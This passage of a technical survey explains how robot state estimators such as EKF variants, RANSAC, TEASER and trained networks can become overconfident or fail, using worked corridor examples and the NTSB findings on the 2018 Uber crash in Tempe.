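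Barrau and Bonnabel give the exact condition for the rotation to remain unobservable in the filter's model. For a sensor that measures range and bearing, the total change in the landmark's estimated position since the start must equal the sum of all corrections to the robot's position. With noisy measurements, this has probability zero. The filter's model then has two unobservable directions instead of three, and the filter gains false information about the heading.

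The standard filter can become overconfident even when the robot's starting pose is defined as the origin, with no uncertainty. Barrau and Bonnabel's simulations started this way, and the filter's heading errors still exceeded its 99% bounds.

### Repairs to the filter

One way to restore the third direction is to change where the filter computes its slopes. The first-estimates filter always uses the first available estimate of each quantity, so the rotation keeps the same numbers throughout, but a poor first estimate affects all later slopes. The *observability-constrained* filter uses points chosen to minimize the linearization error while leaving three directions unobservable. Both filters have the right number of unobservable directions by construction. However, the tangent no longer touches the curve at the current estimate, and Song and colleagues prove that the resulting error is generally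 of first order, as large as the terms an EKF is supposed to keep.

The *invariant* filter keeps the latest estimates but defines the error differently. A standard filter defines the position error as the true position minus the estimated one. The invariant filter also subtracts the part that the heading error would cause by turning the whole map about the origin. In these coordinates, the rotation becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) whatever the estimates are, so changing the estimates cannot make the rotation look observable.

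Barrau and Bonnabel prove that this filter's linearized model leaves all three directions unobservable for every sequence of true states and estimates. They also prove that the information the filter reports along those directions, calculated from the inverse of the covariance, never increases. Brossard and colleagues extend both results to any system whose motion and measurements stay the same under a group of transformations, provided the transformations affect the chosen error in the same way at every state. Examples include navigation with cameras and motion sensors, and teams of robots.

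These theorems remove one cause of overconfidence, but other linearization errors remain, so they don't guarantee that the errors average zero or that the covariance is large enough. Barrau and Bonnabel simulated an "ideal" EKF with slopes computed at the true state, which necessarily has the right unobservable directions. Its NEES, divided by the number of state entries so that a correct filter scores 1, still varied between 1 and 1.7, while the invariant filter's stayed close to 1.

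Song and colleagues asked which error coordinates work in general. They prove that a filter keeps the right number of unobservable directions if those directions are the same for every state when written in the filter's error coordinates. Their proof assumes that the motion is reversible and that the number of unobservable directions does not depend on the state or the trajectory. The converse also holds under an extra technical condition on the measurements.

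This result also gives a procedure for finding suitable coordinates. The engineer writes out the unobservable directions and uses row operations, as when solving linear equations, to remove the state values from them. In the rotation above, adding y times the heading entry to the second entry turns −y into zero, and similar steps clear the other three. Unlike the invariant filter, the resulting *affine* filter needs no special geometric structure, so it also works for maps of planes or of points known to lie on one floor. It can run as an ordinary EKF with one additional step that corrects the covariance after each update.

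Song and colleagues compared the filters in 50 three-dimensional simulated runs over a 473-metre trajectory with 50 landmarks. The table gives the results for one noise setting, and the ideal NEES is again 1.

| Filter | Robot position error (m) | NEES, robot | NEES, landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EKF | 0.57 | 1.29 | 1.46 |
| First-estimates | 0.47 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| Observability-constrained | 0.52 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
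| Invariant | 0.45 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Affine | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The overconfidence was much worse when the landmarks were planes. In one setting, the landmark NEES was 6.7 for the standard filter and 1.1 for the affine filter. A value of 6.7 means the errors were about 2.6 times as large as the covariance indicated.

A nearly consistent filter can be less accurate than an overconfident one. When all the landmarks lay on a floor of known height, the invariant filter could not use the known height. It was nearly consistent, with a NEES of 1.03 for the robot, but its average position error was 1.17 metres, compared with 0.99 metres for the overconfident standard filter and 0.73 metres for the affine filter. All of these runs used simulated noise, and the filters were given its size, so the runs tested only the effect of linearization.

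### Particle filters and batch optimization

A *particle filter* represents the robot's possible states by many weighted samples instead of using tangents. It moves each sample with the exact motion formula and raises the weights of those that fit the measurements. Under mild conditions, its estimates converge to the exact probabilities implied by the model as the number of samples grows. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of that number, so a hundred times as many samples give a tenth of the error. But convergence is guaranteed only in the limit, and a real robot has a finite number of samples. The number needed can grow exponentially with the number of state entries, which is manageable for a position on a known map but not for hundreds of landmarks. Errors can also build up over a long run if the influence of earlier states doesn't fade, as when the state includes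 a fixed map.

Batch optimization searches for the most probable trajectory and map. It computes every slope at the same trajectory, so rotating that trajectory and its map together remains undetectable, and no false heading information arises. In 1,000 simulated runs by Brossard and colleagues, the optimizer iSAM and their own filter had the best consistency of the five methods compared. Optimizers that keep old slopes fixed to save computing time can reintroduce the false heading information.

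The search is generally guaranteed only to converge to a point where no small change improves the fit, and only with suitable safeguards on the step size. This point may be a *local minimum*, with a much better solution elsewhere. Barrau and Bonnabel therefore consider an accurate starting guess critical and suggest using their filter to get one.

Suppose a robot drives once around a loop in 20 equal turns of 18 degrees. If the starting guess has it facing the same way throughout, the search over headings can stop there, with every turn wrong by 18 degrees, because correcting any one turn makes its neighbours worse. The optimizer computes its covariance from the curvature around the point where it stopped, so the covariance can be small even when that point is wrong. In this case, the poor fit to the measured turns would expose the mistake. For some forms of the problem, other methods can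 also certify that a solution is the global optimum, typically when the noise is moderate, but the certificate covers only the fit to the measurements supplied.

### Wrong uncertainty without an alarm

A robot with an EKF is unlikely to detect false heading information by itself, because an error that rotates the whole map cancels out of the innovations, just as the constant bias did in the corridor.

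Song and colleagues show that if the standard and affine filters start from the same estimate with equivalent covariances and receive the same reading, they compute the same new estimate but different covariances. The innovation and its predicted variance are the same in both filters, so the NIS for that reading is also the same and cannot be used to determine which new covariance is right.

A compass could expose the fault. Suppose the parked vehicle's real heading error still has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the filter reports 1.2, and the vehicle turns on a compass accurate to 2 degrees. The average NIS of the first compass reading would be about 5 instead of 1. The filter would also correct only about a quarter of the heading error, while a filter with the right covariance would correct 86%. Without a compass or another absolute reference, the filter would keep reporting a standard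 deviation of 1.2 degrees or less, and its innovations could look normal.

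## The heuristic steps inside classical pipelines

Song and colleagues gave their simulated filters the correct landmark for every measurement and the true noise level. A robot in a real building has neither, so its software must decide which door a reading came from, whether the robot has been in this corridor before and how much weight to give each sensor. It does this with *heuristic steps*, rules and thresholds that engineers keep because they work in practice. No theorem shows that their output is right, and the proofs about filters and optimizers apply only to what happens afterwards.

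### Matching readings to landmarks

Most systems match readings to landmarks by distance. The filter computes a reading's NIS for each landmark on the map. A gate removes the landmarks whose NIS is too high, and the *nearest-neighbour* rule assigns the reading to the remaining landmark with the lowest NIS. *Simultaneous Localization and Mapping (SLAM)* (Bailey and Durrant-Whyte, 2006) traces the gate to target tracking and calls it extremely unreliable when the robot's position is very uncertain and the gate tests each reading separately.

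Suppose the corridor has identical doors at 10, 12 and 15 metres, and the robot's sensor measures the distance to a door with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. The robot estimates its position as 6.0 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, but it is really at 7.2. A trolley hides the door at 10 metres, so the sensor measures 4.8 metres to the door at 12. The filter predicted 4.0 metres to the first door and 6.0 to the second. The NIS is 0.6 for the first door and 1.4 for the second, so both pass a gate at 3.84, and the rule picks the first because its NIS is lower. The estimate moves to 5.2 metres and its standard deviation shrinks to 20 centimetres. The estimate is now 2 metres off, ten times its reported standard deviation.

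Later readings reinforce the mistake. If the robot stays where it is and measures 4.8 metres again, the first door fits almost perfectly, while the correct door has an NIS of about 49 and fails the gate. Bailey and Durrant-Whyte point out that a filter cannot revise a match after using it, and that a single wrong match can make the map diverge.

The gate's threshold sets the intended rate of rejecting correct matches, but not the rate of accepting wrong ones, which depends on how close together the landmarks are and how similar they look. If the filter is overconfident, the gate is too narrow and rejects more correct matches than intended.

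*Batch gating* is a better rule that tests several matches together. Suppose the sensor also measures 7.8 metres to the door at 15 metres. Separate tests match the two readings to the doors at 10 and 15 metres, which are 5 metres apart, but the readings differ by only 3 metres. Of the three possible pairs, only the doors at 12 and 15 metres are 3 metres apart, so the joint test finds the right answer. Bailey and Durrant-Whyte describe one such method that needs no estimate of the robot's position. They consider batch gating often sufficient, partly because confusing two landmarks that are close together does little harm. It may not be enough in large, complex environments. For instance, if the doors were evenly spaced, shifting every match by one door would fit the readings just as well.

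A robot can also keep several hypotheses and wait for more data. When it may have returned to a known place, Bailey and Durrant-Whyte recommend keeping a separate hypothesis for each suspected match and one for "no loop". Each hypothesis needs its own map estimate, so the software has to drop the unlikely ones and keep only as many as the available computing power allows.

### Keyframes and loop closures

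Batch optimizers can't keep every camera image or laser scan, so they retain a selection called *keyframes*. A typical rule adds a keyframe when the robot has moved a set distance, or when less than a set fraction of earlier features is still in view. If keyframes are too far apart, neighbouring ones share too few features and the robot loses track of its motion. If they are too close together, the optimizer may fall behind, and it may also become overconfident by treating nearly identical images as independent evidence.

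To detect loop closures, the software commonly scores how similar the current view is to earlier ones and accepts a match above a threshold, often after a geometric check. Different places can score as similar in a building with repetitive architecture. Bailey and Durrant-Whyte describe a method that considerably reduces false matches by comparing whole sequences of images and discounting features that many places share.

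A single false loop closure can ruin a map. Suppose a robot drives 30 metres along a corridor, and its wheel odometry measures each metre with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The far end looks like the start, so the front end adds a loop closure that puts them at the same place, also with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Least squares then shrinks the 30-metre corridor to about 1 metre. Keeping the corridor at its true length would give the loop closure an error of 300 standard deviations, which contributes 90,000 to the sum of squared errors. Shrinking it gives each of the 31 measurements an error of about 9.7 standard deviations, for a sum of about 2,900.

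Smaller mistakes are harder to detect than a fit this poor. After 100 metres using wheel odometry alone, the position estimate has a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the robot then confuses two similar doors 1.5 metres apart, the false loop closure has an NIS of about 2.2 and passes the gate. A robot needs loop closures most after a long drift, which is also when geometry can rule out the fewest wrong ones. A stricter similarity threshold admits fewer false loops but misses more real ones, and estimation theory doesn't determine where to set it.

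### RANSAC and the hardness of rejecting outliers

A wrong match is an *outlier*, a measurement that the assumed noise model does not describe. The most widely used defence is RANSAC, short for "random sample consensus". Suppose a robot has two laser scans of the same room and a list of matched points, many of them wrong, and needs the rotation and translation that align the scans. RANSAC works as follows:

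1. Pick three matches at random, the fewest that fix a rotation and translation in three dimensions.
2. Compute the alignment from those three.
3. Count how many other matches agree with it to within a set distance.
4. Repeat, keep the alignment with the most agreement, and recompute it from all the matches that agree.

The number of trials follows from a short calculation. If a fraction w of the matches is correct, a sample of s matches is entirely correct with probability wˢ. The chance that N samples all contain an error is (1 − wˢ)ᴺ. For a probability p of at least one clean sample, the robot therefore needs

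N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − wˢ).

For a 99% chance of drawing at least one three-point sample with no wrong matches, RANSAC needs 35 trials when half the matches are correct, 574 when 20% are, and about 36,800 when 5% are. *TEASER* (Yang, Shi and Carlone, 2020) reports that researchers consider 95% wrong matches common in three-dimensional scans. It shows an example at that rate in which RANSAC returns a wrong alignment without warning after 10,000 trials. The formula gives 10,000 trials only a 71% chance of including a sample with no wrong matches.

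Even three correct matches give a poor rotation when the points lie close together and the readings are noisy. A wrong alignment may also, by chance, fit more matches than the right one. The engineer must choose how close two points have to be to count as agreeing, and usually doesn't know the true fraction of correct matches.

Instead of sampling at random, one could try to compute the best answer directly. Carlone (2022), in *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception*, sets out three ways to define it:

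- *Least trimmed squares* assumes a known number of outliers and keeps the remaining measurements that fit best together.
- *Consensus maximization* looks for the largest set of measurements that one estimate fits to within a fixed error.
- *Truncated least squares* adds up the squared errors but caps each one, so that a wildly wrong match costs no more than a moderately wrong one.

Capping the penalty for violating the loop closure would have kept the corridor map from shrinking. With a cap of 9, corresponding to three standard deviations, leaving the corridor at 30 metres would give a far smaller total penalty than shrinking it.

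The optimum is hard to find. Least trimmed squares is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. For the other two, researchers have proved that, under standard complexity assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the quality of even an approximate solution in every case. Carlone describes work on consensus maximization as traditionally split between fast heuristics without guarantees and exact solvers whose running time can grow exponentially.

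### Certifiable solvers and their conditions

Worst-case results don't rule out algorithms that solve most practical cases and provide a check on whether they succeeded. Yang and colleagues call such algorithms *certifiable* and developed one, TEASER, that aligns two sets of three-dimensional points.

Rotating or shifting a scan doesn't change the distances between its points. So if two matches are both correct, the two points are equally far apart in both scans, except for noise. When the scale is known, TEASER can look for the largest group of matches in which every pair passes this test, much as the batch gate compared the distance between two doors. This removes many outliers before TEASER estimates the rotation.

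TEASER solves for scale, rotation and translation in turn, using truncated least squares. Rotation is the hard part, so TEASER replaces the rotation problem with a relaxed one that has fewer constraints and is much easier to solve. Because the relaxed problem allows more solutions, its lowest cost cannot be higher than the original's. If TEASER finds a rotation with exactly this cost, no better rotation exists, and the result is certified as optimal. In experiments on standard benchmarks, TEASER tolerated more than 99% outliers when the scale was known, and a faster version ran in milliseconds.

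The method assumes that the noise on correct matches stays within a bound that the engineer must supply. The certificate covers only the fit, so the true rotation could still be different.

Carlone addresses that gap with *estimation contracts*, which are conditions on the measurements under which an algorithm is guaranteed to return an estimate close to the truth. He proves error bounds for all three formulations when well under half the measurements are outliers, even if an adversary chooses the outliers. Depending on the theorem, extreme values must also be rare among the correct measurements, or enough of them must depend noticeably on each direction of the state. Carlone's experiments suggest that real data often meet such conditions. However, most of the proofs apply to computationally demanding relaxations, and the less demanding ones that work well in practice mostly lack equivalent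 guarantees.

TEASER's 99% is compatible with a limit of one half because the effect of outliers depends on whether they are consistent with each other. Random wrong matches imply many different alignments, so even a small group of correct ones can stand out. Carlone explains that if most measurements support the same wrong answer, all three formulations can return an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth.

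### When the landmarks move

Outliers that agree with one another are a practical problem because SLAM usually assumes a static world. Bailey and Durrant-Whyte define the state as the robot's pose and the positions of stationary landmarks. Carlone gives the example of a robot that estimates its motion from camera features while a large moving object fills most of the view.

Suppose a delivery robot is waiting beside a bus, and 60% of the features in its image are on the bus. If the bus pulls forward at one metre per second, the largest consistent set of features will match a robot rolling backwards at that speed. A certifiable solver could find this motion and correctly certify it as optimal. The reported uncertainty would be small because hundreds of features fit the estimate. The robot's wheel counters would reveal the error only if the software compared them with the camera estimate.

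For such cases, Carlone adapts an algorithm that returns a short list of estimates, at least one of which is close to the truth with high probability. In his experiments, a version that needs less computation recovered all the estimates when different groups of measurements had different causes. For the robot beside the bus, the list could include both "standing still" and "rolling backwards". Another rule would then have to pick one, perhaps by choosing the one that agrees with the wheel measurements.

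A landmark can also move between visits. If a parked van becomes part of the map and is gone the next morning, the robot may match its readings to the wrong object or fail to recognise the place. Engineers can use a trained network to remove vehicles and people from the images before matching, but the network's mistakes then affect the map.

### Choosing the noise values

In the example of the bad rangefinder, we saw that a wrong R can make an update worse than no update. Engineers often set Q and R by trial and error. If they have recordings with the true states, for example from a more accurate external sensor, the standard method is to measure the noise directly. R is the covariance of the differences between the actual readings and the readings the true states should have produced. Q is the covariance of the errors in the motion model.

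Greenberg and colleagues tested this method in radar simulations that violate the Kalman filter's assumptions. Their alternative, the *optimized Kalman filter*, uses the same equations but learns Q and R. They run the filter on recorded trajectories, calculate the squared error of its estimates and adjust Q and R by gradient descent, as in training a neural network. To keep Q and R valid covariance matrices, they write each as a triangular matrix times its own transpose. Training on 1,500 simulated radar targets took a few minutes on eight processor cores.

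Tuning the filter by training gave a lower error than tuning it from measured noise in all 20 comparisons, which covered five radar scenarios and four versions of the filter. The squared error with measured noise was about 20% higher on average, although the median difference was about 11% and some differences were negligible. In the most realistic scenario, with turning and accelerating targets, training reduced the standard filter's mean squared error from 125.9 to 118.8.

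The largest gain for the standard filter came in the simplest scenario, where the error fell by 44%, from 152 to 84. The filter has to compute the expected radial speed from an approximate direction to the target. If a target crosses the line of sight at 100 metres a second and the direction is wrong by a tenth of a radian, the expected radial speed is wrong by about 10 metres a second, twice the standard deviation of the radar's speed noise. The standard method computes the noise at the true position, so it leaves out this error and the filter gives the speed readings too much weight. Training raised the noise value for speed about thirteenfold relative to the values for position.

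Better noise measurements would not have fixed the problem. In the realistic scenario, a version of the filter that expressed radar noise in angles and distance had an error of 145.6 with measured noise values, 139.3 with the exact radar noise and 117.9 with trained values. Giving the standard method more data increased its error in the same scenario. Training also helped outside the radar simulations, reducing the mean squared error by 18% in predicting where pedestrians in real videos would be in the next frame, and by 10% in a simulation of a car locating itself with lidar, a laser scanner.

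Whether the team's neural filter beat the Kalman filter also depended on how the Kalman filter was tuned. The neural filter used a recurrent network to predict the target's acceleration and the noise covariances. It beat a Kalman filter with measured noise values in both scenarios where the team compared them, but lost in both to one with trained noise values. A variant that also predicted the measurement matrix had lower squared error than the trained Kalman filter for targets that flew straight, but it scored very badly on a measure that also penalizes wrong uncertainty estimates.

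Greenberg and colleagues found ten published studies that compared a trained network with a Kalman filter that had not received equivalent training. Three measured the filter's noise, three used heuristics and three did not address the settings. The tenth discussed how sensitive the filter was to its settings but trained only the network. The networks may still be better, but the experiments can't show whether the network's structure or its training made the difference.

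Trained noise values have a disadvantage for self-assessment. *The Fragility of Noise Estimation in Kalman Filter* (Greenberg, Mannor and Yannay, 2021) acknowledges that they no longer have an independent physical meaning as noise. In the simplest radar scenario, multiplying all of R by the same number leaves the estimates unchanged, so training for accuracy cannot determine its overall size. The trained position entries were about a third of the true noise variances. The reported covariance scales with R in this case, so it would also be about a third of its value with R rescaled to match the true position noise. The problem isn't inevitable, since the trained filter scored best in the realistic scenario on the measure that includes uncertainty. But an engineer who trains a filter for accuracy has to test its consistency separately. Training also isn't guaranteed to find the best values.

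### Weights in the planner

A planner commonly chooses the trajectory with the lowest total cost, and engineers set how much each consideration, such as travel time, comfort or distance from people, contributes to that total. For example, if a robot has to pass somebody standing in its path, stepping c metres aside might add c² to the total, and coming closer than one metre might add w(1 − c)², where w is the weight on distance from people. The total is lowest at c = w/(1 + w), so a weight of 1 gives half a metre of clearance and a weight of 4 gives 80 centimetres. An optimizer can provably find the minimum for either weight, but engineers have to choose the weight by judging how the robot should treat people.

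Engineers usually adjust the weights until the robot's behaviour looks right in simulation and on test drives. Trisovic and colleagues' racing controller uses a trained network to tune them instead. Wrong weights affect the state estimate only indirectly, through the robot's motion. For instance, if the planner puts too much weight on time, the robot may drive fast enough to blur its camera images and make its wheels slip.

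### Tracking rules and the Tempe crash

Tracking other road users also requires rules. A typical tracker starts a track after several detections and deletes it after a set number of missed detections. If it runs ten times a second and allows five misses, a pedestrian who walks behind a parked van drops out of the robot's state estimate after half a second.

A different tracking rule contributed to a death in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck a woman pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's logs to reconstruct what the software had computed. The car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet (107 metres) away, but never identified her as a pedestrian.

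| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
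| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a likely goal that depended on its label. It generally gave vehicles and bicycles in a lane the goal of following that lane. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions. Speed can't be calculated from a single position, so each change discarded the evidence that the woman was moving across the road. The software had no goal for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, but it could predict such a crossing from measured speed if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian.

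The NTSB does not state how Uber's classifier worked, but it was very probably a trained network, as was usual in self-driving cars by 2018. But Uber's engineers designed the rules that discarded the tracking history, assigned goals and limited braking. The classifier's changing labels would have done less harm if the tracker had kept the positions.

The braking rules took effect 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software detected that a collision was imminent. To avoid violent reactions to false alarms, Uber had limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. Stopping from 43 miles per hour within these limits takes about 40 metres, but only about 22 remained. In such an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator time to take over. If the crash was then unavoidable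 within the limits, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually instead of braking as hard as possible.

At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within the same limits. A correct prediction at that point would have left just enough room to stop, assuming no delay in the software or brakes.

The operator should have intervened, but she was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the crash. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, her failure to monitor the road and the system was the probable cause. The agency also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, among other factors.

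Before resuming testing in December 2018, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake even if it could only soften an impact. Uber also ran a September 2018 version on the sensor data recorded before the crash. It told the NTSB that this version correctly identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Because this version contained many changes and also classified her correctly, the result doesn't show how much difference the tracking rule alone would have made.

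The crash shows how much a classical guarantee depends on the steps before it. Even if a perfect Kalman filter had estimated the woman's speed, any proof about its estimate would have covered only the readings since the system last changed her label. But the investigators could identify the rule that discarded the earlier readings, find each time it did so in the log, and connect each one to a wrong prediction. Uber could then replace the rule. Engineers could also have examined it before the crash. Uber's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they occasionally encountered pedestrians crossing in the middle of the block.

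## What an end-to-end learned stack gives up

The NTSB could trace the Tempe crash to particular rules because Uber's software stored a label, a position and a predicted path for each object. An image-to-action network stores none of these under a name. It also lacks the five things on which the Kalman filter's proof and running check depend:

1. a declared state
2. models of motion and measurement, fixed before the robot runs
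3. a stated noise model
4. an update rule derived from these models
5. a predicted measurement to compare with the real one.

The filter's guarantee therefore doesn't carry over to such a network. The network may still be accurate, and engineers may be able to give it some other kind of guarantee.

### The five premises in the corridor

Suppose the corridor robot now runs a network that turns camera images into wheel speeds, trained on recordings of a person driving it.

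An engineer defined the filter's state as position and speed, but the network has only unnamed activations. Without a declared quantity, an engineer cannot define an estimation error, and so cannot prove anything about that error or compute the normalized estimation error squared (NEES).

The filter's models are short formulas. One adds the distance travelled to the position, and another subtracts the position from 20 metres to predict the range. The network has millions of weights, which training adjusts until the output resembles the driver's commands. Anything the weights capture about wheels and walls is spread among them. If a mechanic fits larger wheels, an engineer corrects one number in the filter's motion model. The network has no single number for wheel size, so the engineer has to retrain it on new recordings or test whether the old weights still work.

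The noise model consists of Q and R. An engineer can check R against the rangefinder's data sheet or recorded errors, and replace it if it is wrong. The network's training images contain blur and glare, and training may well reduce a blurred image's influence on the wheel speed, but no weight in the network is a variance that an engineer could check.

The filter's update rule is derived from the models and the noise values, so its estimate is provably optimal when they are right. The network's weights come from gradient descent, which changes them in small steps to reduce a training loss. No comparable derivation shows that the final weights produce the best estimate under a stated model.

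A network that receives one image at a time also has nothing to update, because it keeps nothing from the previous image. Other networks receive a window of recent images. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) finds that transformers, the type of network behind most VLAs, construct an effective state from a finite history of observations. If the window covers five seconds and a van hides a pedestrian for six, no image in the window shows her. A filter can carry her last position and speed forward, with growing uncertainty, for as long as the tracking rules allow.

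The last premise makes it possible to raise an alarm when somebody steps in front of the rangefinder. The network receives an image with a person in it and outputs a wheel speed. That speed may be right, but the network didn't predict the image, so there is no innovation, which is the gap between a predicted and an actual measurement. A network that predicted the next image would also have to output how much the real image should differ from the prediction, so that an engineer could distinguish a normal gap from an alarming one.

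A supporter of end-to-end learning could fairly reply that the building manager cares about collisions, not position errors, and can test for collisions directly. But the network itself provides neither an alarm nor a proof that covers every run within listed assumptions. Engineers have to add these outside the network, for example with a verified safety layer.

### What squared-error training supplies

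Training does supply something that resembles a filter's estimate. Suppose that the network outputs the robot's position instead of a wheel speed, and that engineers train it on squared error with the true positions as targets. Fix one input z, such as a particular image, and let x be the true position and g the network's output. Averaged over all training cases with that input, the squared error is

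E[(x − g)² | z] = Var(x | z) + (E[x | z] − g)².

The variance term is the spread of the true positions among these cases, and no choice of g can reduce it. The other term is zero only if g equals E[x | z], the average of these positions, or *conditional mean*. The Kalman filter computes the same quantity when its assumptions hold and the noise is Gaussian. The result for squared error doesn't require linear motion or Gaussian noise, but it does require a flexible enough network, enough data and training that finds the best weights.

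The average is over the training distribution, so it can be an odd estimate of position. Suppose a corridor has two identical doors, and 90% of the training images of a door come from the 6-metre mark and 10% from the 12-metre mark. The best output for such an image is 6.6 metres, where none of the images were taken. The true positions have a standard deviation of 1.8 metres around that value, but the network doesn't output this spread. If the robot later spends equal time at both doors, the correct average becomes 9.0 metres, but the network still outputs 6.6. A filter can start from an equally wrong assumption, but the assumption is written as an explicit number that an engineer can find and change.

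Averaging also means that large errors add little to the training loss if they are rare. An error of one metre in 1% of cases adds 0.01 square metres, the same as an error of 10 centimetres in every case. If that 1% consists of corridors that end in a glass wall, the robot can regularly misjudge glass and still have a low average loss.

The loss that remains after perfect training is the variance term averaged over all inputs, so it can't replace the covariance, which applies to a particular moment. Engineers can train a network to also output an uncertainty, and the section on self-assessment covers how reliable these outputs are.

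For actions, the conditional mean can be dangerous. If half the demonstrators steer left around a person and half steer right, the average command is to drive straight at the person. VLAs such as π0.5 avoid this with *flow matching*, which trains the network to sample from the range of demonstrated actions. Repeated samples show how much the demonstrators' actions varied, but not how uncertain the robot's position is.

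### Positions that call for the same action

A network trained only on actions may keep much less information than a state estimate contains. Suppose the driver in the recordings always travelled down the 20-metre corridor at full speed until two metres before the end wall and then slowed down. The network can reproduce the driver's commands perfectly if it only detects whether the wall is closer than two metres. Internally, it may not distinguish the 6-metre mark from the 9-metre mark, because the driver's wheel speed is the same at both and confusing them never increases the training loss.

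This causes no problem until the task changes. To make the robot stop at a door at the 12-metre mark, the manager can give a classical robot a new goal, but has to retrain the network because its old task did not require it to register the door.

The training target affects what information a network has to keep. Training it to predict the next range reading would penalise it for confusing 6 metres with 9, because the readings differ by 3 metres. Training it to choose actions only requires information that separates one action from another, although the network may keep more.

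### How small mistakes compound

Learning from demonstrations has a further problem, because the network's commands determine which images it receives next. A good driver keeps the robot in the middle of the corridor, so the recordings contain few images taken close to a wall. If the network steers slightly wrong, the robot drifts towards a wall, where the camera images are unlike those in training, and the next command is more likely to be wrong too.

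A short calculation gives the worst case. Suppose the network picks a wrong command with probability ε at each step as long as it stays in situations the driver visited, and never recovers after its first mistake. A first mistake at step t spoils that step and all later ones. Over a run of T steps, the expected number of bad steps is therefore at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

Suppose a robot trained by imitation issues ten commands a second, makes a mistake on one in a thousand, and can have the rest of its run spoiled by a single mistake. On average, a ten-second run then has at most about 5 bad steps out of 100, and a 100-second run has at most about 500 out of 1,000. If each mistake spoiled only one step, the averages would be 0.1 and 1. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a general bound of this form in 2010, in which the extra cost of imitation grows with the square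 of the run's length. Some problems do show quadratic growth, but in others the robot recovers easily and does much better than the bound.

A year later, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a fix called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The network drives the robot, an expert labels each situation the robot reaches with the right command, and engineers retrain the network on the old and new data together. After enough rounds, at least one of the networks falls short of the expert's performance by an amount that grows only in proportion to the run's length. This guarantee requires that the expert could recover from any single mistake with limited loss of performance, and that some network can fit the pooled data well. Labelling is laborious for human experts, but in simulation a program with full knowledge of the state can do it, such as the long-horizon controller that Trisovic and colleagues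 used as the teacher for their racing system.

The Kalman filter does not have this problem, because a known command doesn't change its estimation error, even if the command is bad. A robot with a perfect filter can still plan badly, but its planning mistakes don't violate the filter's assumptions as long as the linear models hold wherever the robot ends up.

### Transformers that behave like filters

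One objection to the five-premise argument is that a network might learn to be a Kalman filter. Goel and Bartlett (2023), in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, proved that a transformer with a single attention layer can approximate one as closely as desired. Their result covers the filter with a constant gain L for an observable linear system with constant matrices.

Their construction feeds the transformer's past estimates back in, together with the measurements. For each of the last H steps, it computes the estimate that the Kalman rule would produce from the stored pair:

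x̃ = (A − LC) x̂ + L y.

Here A and C are the motion and measurement matrices, called F and H earlier. The attention layer outputs a weighted average of these candidates. Each weight is proportional to exp(−β d²), where d is the candidate's distance from the newest one. If β is large, almost all the weight goes to candidates that are very close to the newest, so the output is close to the Kalman estimate. Goel and Bartlett also prove that the small remaining errors don't build up over time, because the matrix A − LC keeps shrinking them. Halving the permitted error requires a β four times as large.

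In the corridor, with a gain of 0.8, ten stored steps and a tolerance of one centimetre, the paper's formula gives a β of about 290,000 per square metre. A candidate one centimetre from the newest one then gets less than a trillionth of the newest one's weight. This practically switches off the attention mechanism and leaves the Kalman rule.

This doesn't refute the argument, because whoever builds the transformer has to write A, C and L into its weights. The builder supplies the declared state, the models, the noise values used to compute the gain, and the derived update rule. The transformer also doesn't output a covariance. Goel and Bartlett distinguish what a network can represent from what it learns and how well that generalizes, and they address only representation.

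In *Can Transformers Learn Optimal Filtering for Unknown Systems?*, Balim, Du and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to predict a system's next measurement, using data from 20,000 random linear systems, each with ten state variables. They tested it on 1,000 new systems without giving it their models. After about 20 steps, it predicted as well as a Kalman filter that had each system's exact model. When the dynamics changed halfway through a run, it recovered, though more slowly than at the start because its input still contained data from the old system.

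Balim and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse the trained transformer is than the best one of the same design, on average over systems like those in training. With M training systems and T steps from each, the bound shrinks roughly as 1/√(MT), so halving it takes about four times the data. This statistical guarantee applies to average loss. It doesn't cover any single system or run, and it doesn't give the size of the error in an individual prediction. They also found that the transformer performed worse when the influence of past states faded slowly and when the test systems differed from those in training.

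A trained transformer's computation depends on its size and its task. *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* (Akram and Vikalo, 2024) compared a transformer's predictions with those of several classical algorithms. Large models with many past measurements came close to the Kalman filter. Small models or short histories gave results more like ordinary regression, which doesn't track a changing state. The same large model came close to the filter without the noise covariances in its input. When the motion matrix was also missing, the model's predictions resembled those of simple gradient descent for a system with eight state entries, but approached those of the Kalman filter for a system with two.

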